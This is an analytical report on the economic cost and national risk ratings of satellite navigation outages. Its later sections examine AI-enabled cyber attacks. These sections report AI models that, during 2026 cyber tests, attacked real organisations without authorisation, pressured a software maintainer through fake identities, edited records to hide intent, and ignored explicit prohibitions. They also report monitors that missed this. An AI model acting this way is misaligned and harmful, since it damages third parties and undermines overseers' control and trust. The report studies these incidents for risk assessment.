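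Except for telecoms, Mason and colleagues mostly kept RTI's estimates and adjusted them for inflation, even for ports and vehicle fleets, where they thought the estimates were too high. Their national total is $785 million to $1,318 million a day, and RTI's $1 billion is near the middle of that range. Nearly all of the difference between the low and high figures depends on whether the outage comes in planting season.

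RAND's summary describes the cost of a nationwide outage as "tens to hundreds of millions of dollars per day", which fits poorly with its own total, the low end of which is close to $800 million. RAND added that a backup would prevent only part of the damage, and that a government deciding whether to buy one should count only that part. It judged a state-funded backup hard to justify on those grounds, and also thought that the threat of spoofing should not affect the decision. "Surprisingly low" describes the cost relative to the price of a backup, and does not mean that RAND found a much smaller loss than RTI did.

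### What past jamming shows

Mason and colleagues also looked at places that had lost the signal. In January 2007 the US Navy accidentally jammed GPS in San Diego for two hours. A local news organisation found that about 150 phone masts had lost GPS, but that the network operators had switched to other timing methods and reported no loss of service to customers. This contrasts with a magazine article four years after the jamming, which described the result as chaos.

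Two hours is too short to tell us much, since even the specialists who expected mobile networks to fail thought they would run normally for a day. South Korea is a better test, because North Korea jammed GPS there for six days in the spring of 2016. Interference was reported on 1,007 aircraft, 715 ships and 1,786 phone base stations, and some fishing boats had to return to port. Mason and colleagues reasoned by analogy with RTI's forecasts that the port of Incheon should have largely shut down for several days and its mobile network should have lost 40% of its function by the sixth day. Instead, the port handled more containers that April than in any previous month, and 11% more than a year earlier, while the phone network had no major disruption.

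This is the best evidence for RAND's view, and it counts heavily against the idea that ports stop working when GPS does. It is weaker evidence about phone networks, because the count of base stations shows how many reported jamming but not how long each went without a usable signal. A base station that regains a good signal for part of each day can keep correcting its clock. The jamming was also regional, as Mason and colleagues acknowledge, whereas RTI and London Economics estimated the cost of losing satellite navigation across an entire country.

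### Objections to RAND

RAND's estimate of zero cost for telecoms is out of date. Mason and colleagues based it on information from 2018, when TDD was a small part of American networks, and 5G has since made TDD much more common. Even for FDD masts, a year looks too long compared with the three weeks in the table that O'Connor and colleagues reproduced. Putting RTI's average for telecoms back into RAND's total would raise the total to between about $1.1 billion and $1.7 billion a day.

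Their point about familiar journeys is sound, but it doesn't fully address London Economics's expectation that lost drivers would slow down everyone else. On a busy road, a few hesitant drivers at a junction can delay hundreds of people who know the way. Such delays still seem unlikely to add 18% to every journey in the country, and London Economics has since cut its estimate for roads.

People can also fall back on old methods only if they still have the equipment and remember how to use it. London Economics warned that many users have lost both. Norwegian companies and public bodies reported the same in *Samfunnsøkonomisk analyse av satellittbaserte PNT-tjenester* (Johnsen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consultancy Menon Economics for the Norwegian government. Several interviewees had also discovered that systems they thought were independent of satellites relied on them.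 An organisation can't plan for a dependence it doesn't know about, though it may still improvise a way around it.

Mason and colleagues would agree with part of this. They recommended keeping older skills and equipment in use and warned that the real danger might come later, if companies removed their safety margins to save money. Their estimate reflects how well Americans could have adapted in about 2018. If the older skills have faded since then, an outage would cost more now, even if nobody has started using satellites for anything new.

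### Newer estimates

Johnsen and colleagues provide the most detailed recent figures. They interviewed people from more than 40 organisations and estimated that a seven-day outage would cost Norway 3.38 billion kroner, excluding defence, or about £250 million on the conversion they used for the British study. The petroleum industry accounts for 54% of the total, because rigs and supply ships use satellites to hold their position at sea. The next largest losses are in shipping, at 590 million kroner, and construction, at 351 million. The researchers estimated no losses for finance and electricity and only 2 million kroner for telecoms, because they expected backup clocks to keep those sectors running for a week.

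Johnsen and colleagues also adjusted London Economics' British estimate for the smaller size of Norway's economy and got 17.5 billion kroner, about five times their own result. London Economics did not list petroleum as a sector. Without petroleum, the Norwegian total is 1.55 billion kroner, and the adjusted British figure is about eleven times as large. Johnsen and colleagues think British transport is more congested, so delays there spread further. They also assumed that satellite positioning matters to a much smaller share of emergency calls than London Economics did.

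Two recent American figures are much higher than RTI's, and both come from people with something to promote. NextNav (2024), a company that wants permission to run its own ground-based alternative to GPS, commissioned one from the consultancy Brattle Group, which estimated that an outage would cost $1.6 billion for one day and up to $58.2 billion for 30 days. NextNav presents the one-day figure alongside RTI's $1 billion, so it may be an update of RTI's work rather than an independent check.

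The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) sent regulators a coalition letter disputing Brattle's assumption that a solar storm could cause a 30-day outage, noting that the May 2024 storm had not caused a sustained nationwide outage. This is a fair criticism of the length Brattle chose, but a storm as large as the Carrington event would be much stronger than the 2024 storm, so GPS surviving the smaller storm doesn't show how it would fare in the larger one.

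Parolini (2026), in the position paper *GNSS The Hidden Load Bearer*, treats the RTI and Brattle figures as lower bounds and proposes $4–6 billion for a one-day outage and $150–200 billion for a 30-day outage. Parolini argues that earlier studies measured the market for satellite-enabled products and missed the value of the timing signal itself. That criticism is unfair to O'Connor and colleagues, whose largest single item is the damage to mobile networks from losing satellite time.

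### Why the totals differ so much

Estimates of what an outage would cost differ largely because economists compare it with different things. London Economics estimated that satellite navigation benefits Britain by £13.6 billion a year, compared with a world in which nobody had ever adopted it. That is £261 million a week, but its estimate for the cost of a week's outage is 29 times as large, because people who suddenly lose a tool are worse off than people who never had it and bought something else. In the most extreme case, tracking emergency vehicles and staff by satellite is worth £110 million a year, but losing it for a week would cost £1.97 billion.

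Mason and colleagues assumed that people in most sectors would fall back to roughly the efficiency of those who work without GPS, so an outage would cost little more than the benefit GPS had been providing. The truth probably lies between the two and varies by industry. RTI estimated that American shipping gained almost nothing from GPS because it already had Loran, a ground-based radio system. But the government has since switched Loran off, so shipping would now lose a great deal in an outage.

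The estimates differ most on emergency services. London Economics' estimate of the loss from trouble locating callers works out at about £2,600 for every call made during the outage, assuming the 31 million emergency calls a year used in the 2017 British study. RAND's estimates are $16 to $100 a call. RAND assumed a short delay to a small share of calls, while London Economics expected the whole system to become overloaded. In the Norwegian estimate, emergency services make up less than 3% of the total. A large exercise in which control rooms worked without satellite positions would help to show which estimate is closest. Until then, the British figure for emergency services, which is nearly half of the £7.64 billion total, looks too high.

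The economists also disagree about whether an outage costs more or less per day the longer it lasts. The table gives the average daily cost for outages of different lengths.

| Estimate | One day | Seven days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Economics, UK | £1.4 billion | £1.1 billion | No estimate |
| Johnsen and colleagues, Norway | No estimate | 0.5 billion kroner | No estimate |
| Brattle, US | $1.6 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.9 billion |
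| O'Connor and colleagues, US | No estimate | No estimate | $1 billion |
| Parolini | $4–6 billion | $5–6 billion | $5–7 billion |

London Economics estimates that the daily cost of an outage falls after the first day, while Brattle estimates that it rises. Both patterns are plausible in different sectors. Drivers learn new routes within days, but clocks drift further every day and a queue of containers grows until someone finds another way to move them. Many people can adapt within a week, and many good clocks stay accurate enough to use for that long, so multiplying a seven-day estimate by four is not a sound way to estimate the cost of a month.

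All the main national cost totals assume that every country's satellite navigation system is unavailable. Losing only GPS would cost less, because many receivers would switch to another system, but none of the studies includes a separate total for that case.

Knock-on failures, by contrast, would raise the cost. London Economics counted a few, such as the losses of food companies that buy British crops, but Mason and colleagues left them out. American government figures suggest that a dollar of lost activity in one industry can cost other industries between almost nothing and a little over a dollar, though Mason and colleagues thought businesses would recover some of that by catching up later. Doubling the top of their range to allow for these losses would give $2.6 billion a day, still well short of Parolini's figure.

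A multiplier of this kind describes ordinary trade between industries, in which a factory that makes less also buys less. It doesn't cover the breakdown of a service that everyone needs. For example, one of the main reasons to expect drivers to cope is that smartphones can find their position from phone masts, but this requires a working mobile network, which may itself depend on satellite time. RNT Foundation's *Norway's dependence on satellite PNT* (2026) stresses that the Norwegian total, like earlier ones, leaves out such damage. Johnsen and colleagues acknowledge this. They consider electricity, finance and telecoms Norway's most serious vulnerabilities, although those sectors add almost nothing to their total of 3.38 billion kroner, and they say that a full estimate would require a model of the whole economy.

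## How governments rate the risk

The cost estimates cover only one part of the risk formula, the consequences of an outage. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention also needs to know how likely an outage is. The UK publishes a figure of 0.2–1% over five years, which critics call far too low. The figure is easy to misread because it covers only one of the ways Britain could lose satellite navigation.

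### How the UK register scores a risk

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) is the public version of a classified assessment that the government uses to plan for emergencies. It covers 89 risks, from terrorist attacks to plant pests. For each one, the responsible department or agency assesses a reasonable worst-case scenario, and outside experts challenge the result.

Every scenario gets two scores from 1 to 5. The impact score combines seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. The likelihood score reflects the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period.

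| Score | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | 1–5% |
| 4 | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions | 5–25% |
| 5 | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions | Above 25% |

The UK's National Risk Register rates likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two years for malicious acts. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that malicious threats can change much more quickly. The different periods make likelihood scores harder to compare than the register suggests. A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year, while a 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year. An attack in the same likelihood band as an accident is therefore about two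 and a half times as likely in any given year.

Analysts estimate the likelihood of accidents and hazards using data, modelling and expert judgement. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, so the likelihood score already includes two of the three terms in the risk formula.

### What the government expects to happen

Loss of PNT first got its own entry in the 2023 register. The scenario in the Cabinet Office's *Loss of Positioning, Navigation and Timing (PNT) services* starts with a severe technical failure in one satellite constellation, caused by faulty hardware or human error. The satellites send corrupted data to users around the world, and the operators have to shut the service down. Within a few hours, transport, communications, finance, energy and emergency services suffer significant disruption or stop completely. Full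 recovery could take up to several weeks.

The entry lists organised crime, jamming and spoofing, state threats and severe space weather as variations on this scenario that are expected to have similar effects but different recovery times.

The estimate of "a few hours" is pessimistic for several of these sectors. Specialists interviewed by O'Connor and colleagues expected American mobile networks to run normally for about a day without GPS, and power grids can operate without precise time. Corrupted data could do damage sooner than a lost signal, but no sector is known to have stopped when thousands of clocks picked up a wrong time from GPS in January 2016.

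The entry also assumes that each sector would switch to older technologies or alternatives. The RNT Foundation objects in *PNT loss on UK National Risk Register* (2023) that many of the older technologies no longer exist and that switching to the rest would take time. This is one of the foundation's better points, because London Economics and the Norwegian researchers found the same problem among the users they studied.

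The government scores the impact at 4, "significant", although the entry's introduction describes the effects as "catastrophic and cascading". On economic cost alone, a 4 fits the estimate of £7.64 billion for a seven-day outage. At the same rate of £1.1 billion a day, the loss would pass £10 billion, the threshold for level 5, after about nine days. An outage of several weeks could therefore deserve a 5 for economic cost, unless people adapted fast enough to reduce the daily loss.

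In *Resilient PNT*, British officials report a 97% dependence on GNSS. Another entry in the register, the Cabinet Office's *Deliberate disruption of UK space systems and space-based services*, similarly says that satellite signals underpin "almost all" of the UK's critical national infrastructure.

It is unclear from the slides whether the 97% is a share of sites, companies or services, or how much an operator must rely on the signal to count as dependent. The slides link to the 2025 register, but its PNT entry does not contain the figure. An exchange that takes its time from satellites but has an atomic clock that can keep good time for months without them would presumably count as dependent, as would a port whose cranes would stop as soon as the signal was lost. The figure is evidence that nearly everyone uses the signals, but not that 97% of infrastructure would fail without them.

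### A score that stayed still while its neighbours rose

The 2023 register gave PNT loss an impact of "significant" and a likelihood of 0.2–1%. The 2025 edition kept both scores.

The ratings appear to be the same in the July 2026 edition. Its guide plots the risks on a grid by number, without naming all of them. PNT loss is almost certainly number 23, because the entries around it follow the same order as in 2025, with accidental disruption of space services at number 22 and a national power failure at 25a. Number 23 has an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 0.2–1%.

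Three related risks have their own entries, and two of them have risen sharply:

| Risk | Period | 2025 score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of PNT through technical failure | 5 years | Significant, 0.2–1% | Significant, 0.2–1% |
| Accidental disruption of space services | 5 years | Moderate, 0.2–1% | Significant, 5–25% |
| Deliberate disruption of space systems | 2 years | Significant, 1–5% | Significant, 5–25% |
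| Severe space weather | 5 years | Significant, 5–25% | Significant, 5–25% |

The guide doesn't explain the two increases. The accidental scenario in 2025 was a collision in orbit whose debris hit other satellites, and the government may have changed the scenario as well as the score. For state and terrorist threats in general, the guide mentions further evidence on impact and likelihood.

These scores affect how much attention each risk gets. In the guide's list of the most significant risks facing the UK, the item on space services includes accidental disruption, deliberate disruption and space weather, but not PNT loss. The guide also gives example priorities for each of England's 38 local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area. Only Cumbria's examples include satellite navigation.

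### Is 0.2–1% too low?

A 1% chance in five years is equivalent to one event in about 500 years, and a 0.2% chance to one in about 2,500 years. GPS has had a full constellation for only 32 years. It has not had a failure on this scale in that time, but such a short record can't show that the risk is as low as the register puts it. Suppose that the true chance were 10% in every five years, ten times the top of the government's range. The chance of getting through 32 years without a failure would still be

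0.9^(32 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.51

or slightly better than even. The government's number must therefore rest mostly on engineering judgement about how GPS might fail and how quickly its operators could repair it.

The other constellations have been less reliable. GLONASS failed in 2014, and Galileo stopped for most of a week in 2019 after an equipment malfunction and mishandling by staff. The Galileo outage resembles the register's scenario, which combines technical failure with human error. If a failure of any constellation counted, 0.2–1% would plainly be too low. But neither failure stopped British transport or telecoms, because most users had GPS. The rating makes sense only as the chance of losing a constellation that Britain can't do without, which at present means GPS.

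The RNT Foundation called the 2023 scores "far too low" and asked whether the government had chosen its assumptions to get a low score. It mainly objected that the assessment covered only equipment failure and human error, the least likely causes, and left out solar storms, criminals and hostile states. As a campaign group, the foundation has an interest in a higher score, but its objection deserves an answer.

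The government's best defence is that it scores the other causes separately. Solar storms, orbital debris and attacks on space systems each have their own entry in the register, so adding them to the PNT score would count them twice. The government also uses a five-year period for every accident and natural hazard in the register, so it did not choose that period to make this risk look small, contrary to the foundation's suspicion.

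Rating PNT failure well below accidental disruption in space is also consistent, because most debris is in low orbits, far below the navigation satellites. A collision there could wreck many communications and imaging satellites without affecting GPS.

So the score is defensible for the scenario it describes, but it greatly understates the chance of losing satellite navigation from any cause. The register does not publish that combined figure, but its scores for the other entries suggest it would be much higher. If the threat stays constant, a 5–25% chance of a deliberate attack in two years becomes roughly 12–51% in five. Many such attacks would have nothing to do with navigation. But if, as an illustration, one in ten caused a national loss of PNT, that alone would add 1.2–5%, more than the whole rating for technical failure. Severe space weather would add more.

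Everyday jamming doesn't fit well into any of these entries. A ship that jams aircraft over the North Sea for 19 minutes doesn't disable a constellation or attack a satellite, and it causes far less national disruption than the register requires. The record of interference in Europe is therefore weak evidence that the PNT score is wrong, although it does show that some states are willing and able to interfere.

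British officials who work on PNT already present system failure, hostile acts and space weather as one national risk in their slides in *Resilient PNT*. The government's spending also suggests a combined view of the risk. A 1% chance of losing £7.64 billion to technical failure is an expected loss of £76 million, but the Treasury has approved more than £450 million for PNT projects between 2025 and 2030. New systems will last longer than five years, which narrows the gap, but technical failure alone would still be a weak justification for spending that much.

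Planners have reasons to prepare for a risk besides its expected loss. RNT Foundation's *PNT Threats, Risks and Disaster* (2025) argues that the most frequent harm is the greatest threat, while the greatest risk is probably something rare and catastrophic. A planner who prepares only for frequent events may be unprepared for a rare one. This is a sound reason not to ignore a risk with a likelihood of 0.2–1%, but it also weakens the foundation's objection to the score, since a risk rated unlikely can still be a high priority.

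A single entry for losing PNT from any cause, with a likelihood for each cause, would answer most of the criticism. It would also help operators, who need to know how long they might be without a signal more than they need to know why. Specialists outside government have pressed governments for years to lead on this. According to RNT Foundation's *"Government must lead" on PNT* (2023), the Royal Institute of Navigation made that case in a report for the National Preparedness Commission, a British body that promotes readiness for crises. RNT Foundation's *Preparedness Must Include Trusted Time, Position and Navigation* (2026) relays another appeal, by Andy Proctor, which the commission published in October 2026.

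### The American assessments

The best-known American judgement of the risk from GPS disruption is qualitative. DHS completed this national estimate in 2011 and issued it at the end of 2012 for official use only. A public interest group later obtained it, without its classified annex, through a freedom of information request. The RNT Foundation quotes the estimate's central finding: "In the short term, the risk to the nation is assessed to be manageable." DHS also judged that the risk to national and economic security would increase over the long term if nobody dealt with the problem.

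DHS expected the risk to grow because infrastructure was coming to depend more on GPS, often without its owners realising, and attackers were likely to notice. Most known disruptions up to then had been unintentional, but the department expected deliberate ones to become more likely as technology advanced.

The foundation dismissed the word "manageable" as inconsistent with the rest of the estimate and a possible excuse for inaction. With hindsight, DHS was right on both counts, since the United States has not had a national emergency from losing GPS and deliberate interference has become far more common around the world. But "manageable" is so vague that it would be hard to prove wrong, and the British numbers, whatever their faults, have the advantage of being easier to test.

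American policy has since put more of the responsibility on users. In February 2020, Executive Order 13905 directed federal agencies to encourage "responsible use" of positioning, navigation and timing (PNT) services, meaning that infrastructure owners should consider the risks when they buy and install equipment that relies on them. Three years later, in slides on the order, Michael Roskind still described many or most critical infrastructure systems as designed on the assumption that GPS data is always available and reliable. *U.S. Space-Based Positioning, Navigation and Timing (PNT) Policy Update* (Martin, 2026) lists the order among current national policies.

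Official statements have also become more serious in tone. CISA now warns that the widespread use of GPS leaves nearly all sectors vulnerable to adversaries who disrupt or manipulate its signal. NIST's *Foundational PNT Profile* (2026), a draft guide to managing the risk, states that American national and economic security depends on the reliable operation and responsible use of PNT. Neither statement gives a numerical likelihood, so they don't directly show whether American officials consider the British figure too low.

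The Norwegian study by Johnsen and colleagues is closer to the American approach than to the British one, because it helps the government decide which sectors to protect but does not rank satellite failure against floods or pandemics.

### Where AI appears

The UK government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The register covers acute risks, which are separate events that need an emergency response. In 2025 the government listed AI among the chronic risks and gave two examples of possible harm: more misinformation, and damage to economic competitiveness if the country handled AI badly.

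The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks and does not plot them on the register's grid. According to its methodology, probabilities work less well for problems that are continuous and affect whole systems, so analysts instead describe how each risk might develop and which others it could make worse. In one worked example, firms face more attacks from AI-designed ransomware and can't hire enough security staff to stop them.

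By 2026 AI featured more prominently in the UK government's account of acute risks. The government's guide warns that AI can automate the launch of cyber attacks, making them faster and more efficient and lowering the barrier to entry. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) mentions the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI when it announces new entries for cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems.

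All of this concerns the first meaning of "AI adversary", a person or state using AI. A different document covers AI systems that act harmfully themselves. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Answering for the Cabinet Office, Jarvis did not promise that it would, but said that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register that includes such scenarios (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The new risks that the government named in July did not include any loss-of-control scenarios.

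The British documents don't link AI directly to satellite navigation. The 2025 entries on loss of positioning, navigation and timing (PNT) and on attacks in space don't mention AI, and the 2026 guide discusses AI in connection with cyber attacks but not with PNT. CISA's warning about adversaries applies whether or not they use AI.

Under the guide, the officials responsible for each acute risk must show at every update how chronic risks, including AI, affect it. For attacks on space systems, better AI tools could raise the estimate of an attacker's capability, and with it the likelihood score. The PNT score measures the chance of a technical failure, so it would not change however much AI helped people to jam, spoof or hack. Any sign in the register that AI is making satellite navigation less safe would therefore appear in the entries for deliberate disruption and cyber attacks.

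## What AI adds for an attacker, on the public evidence

An attacker can deprive others of satellite positioning or timing by interfering with the radio signal or by breaking into the computers that use it. AI probably adds little to radio interference, but it already helps people break into computers.

### Radio interference and computer intrusion

Jamming or spoofing a receiver requires a transmitter within range, which an AI model can't supply or put in place. A model can explain technical material, which might save a beginner some time, but lack of knowledge doesn't seem to have held many people back. Van drivers, car thieves and armed forces already jam or spoof receivers without AI.

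The equipment is also getting easier to obtain for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Shostack (2026), in *Threat Advisory*, warned companies that the tools for GPS attacks were getting cheaper and better, which puts them within reach of groups other than states. The advisory quotes a New York Times report that jammers have become much more sophisticated and available since the start of the war in Ukraine. The advisory doesn't mention AI. Since interference was growing quickly anyway, crediting AI with any further growth would require direct evidence.

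None of the published accounts of the best-known episodes, from the ships near Novorossiysk in 2017 to the aircraft over the North Sea in November 2026, describes anyone using AI to interfere with positioning, navigation or timing. This doesn't prove that it has never happened, because a map of lost signals looks the same whether or not the person operating the transmitter asked a chatbot for help.

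Receivers, time servers and control systems are computers too, and an intruder can attack a networked computer from another continent. Breaking into a well-protected one has traditionally taken rare skills and much patient work, so AI could help an attacker more here. Almost all the public evidence on this concerns computers in general, and it applies to timing equipment as it does to any other infrastructure.

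### How far AI can carry out an attack

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that AI could help at many steps of a cyber attack, including finding weaknesses and writing malicious code. But TechInformed quotes its judgement that fully "autonomous attacks remain limited", because AI systems could not reliably complete long sequences of steps on their own. In research tests, AI agents had run irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors.

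Within three months, AI models had completed a long sequence in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished it in two of ten. By mid-May a Mythos model had reportedly succeeded in six of ten, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. (With only ten attempts each, even the difference between three and six could be chance.)

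Some arithmetic shows why long attacks went from impossible to possible so quickly. If a model completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all 32 is

p³²

If the steps of a 32-step attack were independent, a model that got each step right 90% of the time would complete about 3% of its attempts. At 96.3% per step it would complete 30%, and at 98.4% it would complete 60%. Real steps aren't independent, and an agent can often retry a failed one, but a small gain in reliability can still produce a large gain in completed attacks. An assessment of what AI can't do may therefore go out of date within months.

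AISI also has a seven-step simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, which is closer to an attack on infrastructure. At the start of May, no model had solved it. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 and Mythos had both failed to get past the ordinary office computers that lead to the control system, so the test showed little about their ability to attack the control system itself. By 13 May, according to Tech Jack Solutions, Mythos had completed it. More recently, in early December, the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI carried a headline on its *AI safety* page saying that OpenAI models had cracked what it called the hardest British cybersecurity test.

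The spring simulations had no active defenders, no security monitoring and no penalty for setting off alarms, as The Decoder points out. They are good evidence that AI can take over a poorly protected network, but much weaker evidence that it can take over a well-defended one. Many infrastructure operators have old equipment and few security staff, though, so many of their networks may be poorly protected.

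Governments have taken the results seriously. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027, but expected AI to make intrusions more frequent and more effective. The agency has since issued guidance on preparing for the most capable models, and the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have jointly called for action, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The American government has intervened before models were released. It asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, and had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their cyber abilities, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

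### Documented misuse

Criminals and spies have also used AI models in real attacks. In the best-known case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats* lists chemical manufacturers, financial institutions and government agencies among the targets, and repeats the estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work.

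If that estimate is right and staff time was what limited the group, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations. This is different from helping beginners attack, because the group already had the skill to build its own system around the model. People still chose the targets and approved the important steps. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work.

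Infrastructure operators had been among the victims before. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including emergency services and healthcare providers, and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. In both cases the attackers wanted information or money and had good reasons to leave their victims' services running. The cases show that AI can help people get into organisations of this kind, but not that it can help them then stop a physical process, which usually requires knowledge of the particular site.

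### What developers count as severe harm

The companies that build the most capable models publish frameworks for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI classes a model as "High capability" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

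Even a month without satellite navigation across the whole United States would probably fall short of OpenAI's economic threshold for severe harm. Estimates of the cost range from about $30 billion to $200 billion, and only the highest comes close. It might fall short on casualties too. Mason and colleagues' middle assumption about ambulance delays implies about one extra death a day, or 30 in a month, though London Economics expected much worse disruption. Still, such an outage could count as catastrophic in the British government's risk register, which puts any event that costs tens of billions of pounds in that category, its highest.

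Whatever a particular outage would cost, a model reaches the High level of OpenAI's threshold for cyber attacks if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Such a model would be useful against a phone company, a port or a bank. Safeguards designed for the largest disasters should therefore also obstruct many smaller attacks, as long as the safeguards work and the attacker is using a model that has them.

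Developers have sometimes applied safeguards before they had proof of danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two examples, both involving biological and chemical weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking as High capability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold.

### AI models that attacked real systems during tests

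In all the cases of misuse, a person intended the attack. In 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, several AI models also attacked real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. Their developers or testers had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour.

Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs and finding that Claude models had entered the production systems of three organisations. In September it added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs involving four models. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had left it connected.

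The models behaved differently once they were online:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used what it gained to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company with the same name as the fictional one, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and attacked it.
- An internal research model attacked outside systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on.
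- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had tried and failed to abandon the task.

In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded instead that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, pursuing the task despite the possible harm. In a simulation of a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task.

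AISI's incident in July was worse in some of these respects. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The maintainer refused the code and AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that the margin between success and failure had been narrow in several cases.

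In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. They took the model's summary of its work, made just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated responses, and separately asked it whether the attack would do harm.

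After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition worked far better than evidence of harm, but not well enough to rely on alone.

Other models had the same problem to a lesser extent. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this was partly because it more often recognised that someone might be testing it, so its good behaviour may not carry over fully to real work.

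### What the incidents reveal about infrastructure

Anthropic's summary describes none of the victims as a power, transport, telecoms or timing operator, and AISI's most serious case involved a volunteer-style software project rather than a utility. The incidents provide evidence about how AI agents behave when they have a hard task and an open connection, but no evidence that an agent has disrupted, or tried to disrupt, a public service.

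They do provide some numbers on how often a given system with given access does harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs:

9 ÷ 43 ≈ 21%

Anthropic's own review found a much lower rate. The three incidents it disclosed in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is nearly 5,000 times higher, mainly because the two rates measure different things. AISI gave its models an open connection and an extremely hard task, while most of the runs Anthropic reviewed probably offered no way out, or no reason to look for one. AISI's runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents built on what others had left behind.

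Neither rate applies to an AI agent that schedules repairs for a railway or helps a phone company find faults. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyber attack. That is plausible, but Anthropic also admits that its testing before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. An operator considering whether to give an agent access to important equipment would want a rate measured on that kind of work, and these investigations did not produce one.

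Security specialists disagree about how much of this is new. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, by Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, treats the Anthropic incidents as a failure of containment. It likens them to an earlier failure, in which an OpenAI test agent escaped its test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks the security basics of the past thirty years still determine the outcome. His view has good support. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and in AISI's case a human reviewer's ordinary caution stopped the malicious code.

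In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN Scientific Panel on AI accepts that the Hugging Face breach involved neglect of basic security, but it is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat uncertainty about one as a reason to think that AI systems will stay controllable.

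Both views are compatible with the evidence so far. Containment would have prevented these incidents. But agents are useful largely because people connect them to real systems, and a connected agent has to behave well even when nothing is blocking it. The failure of one kind of monitor is more worrying than the breaches. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors, which check a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Its monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

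### Whether more people will be able to attack

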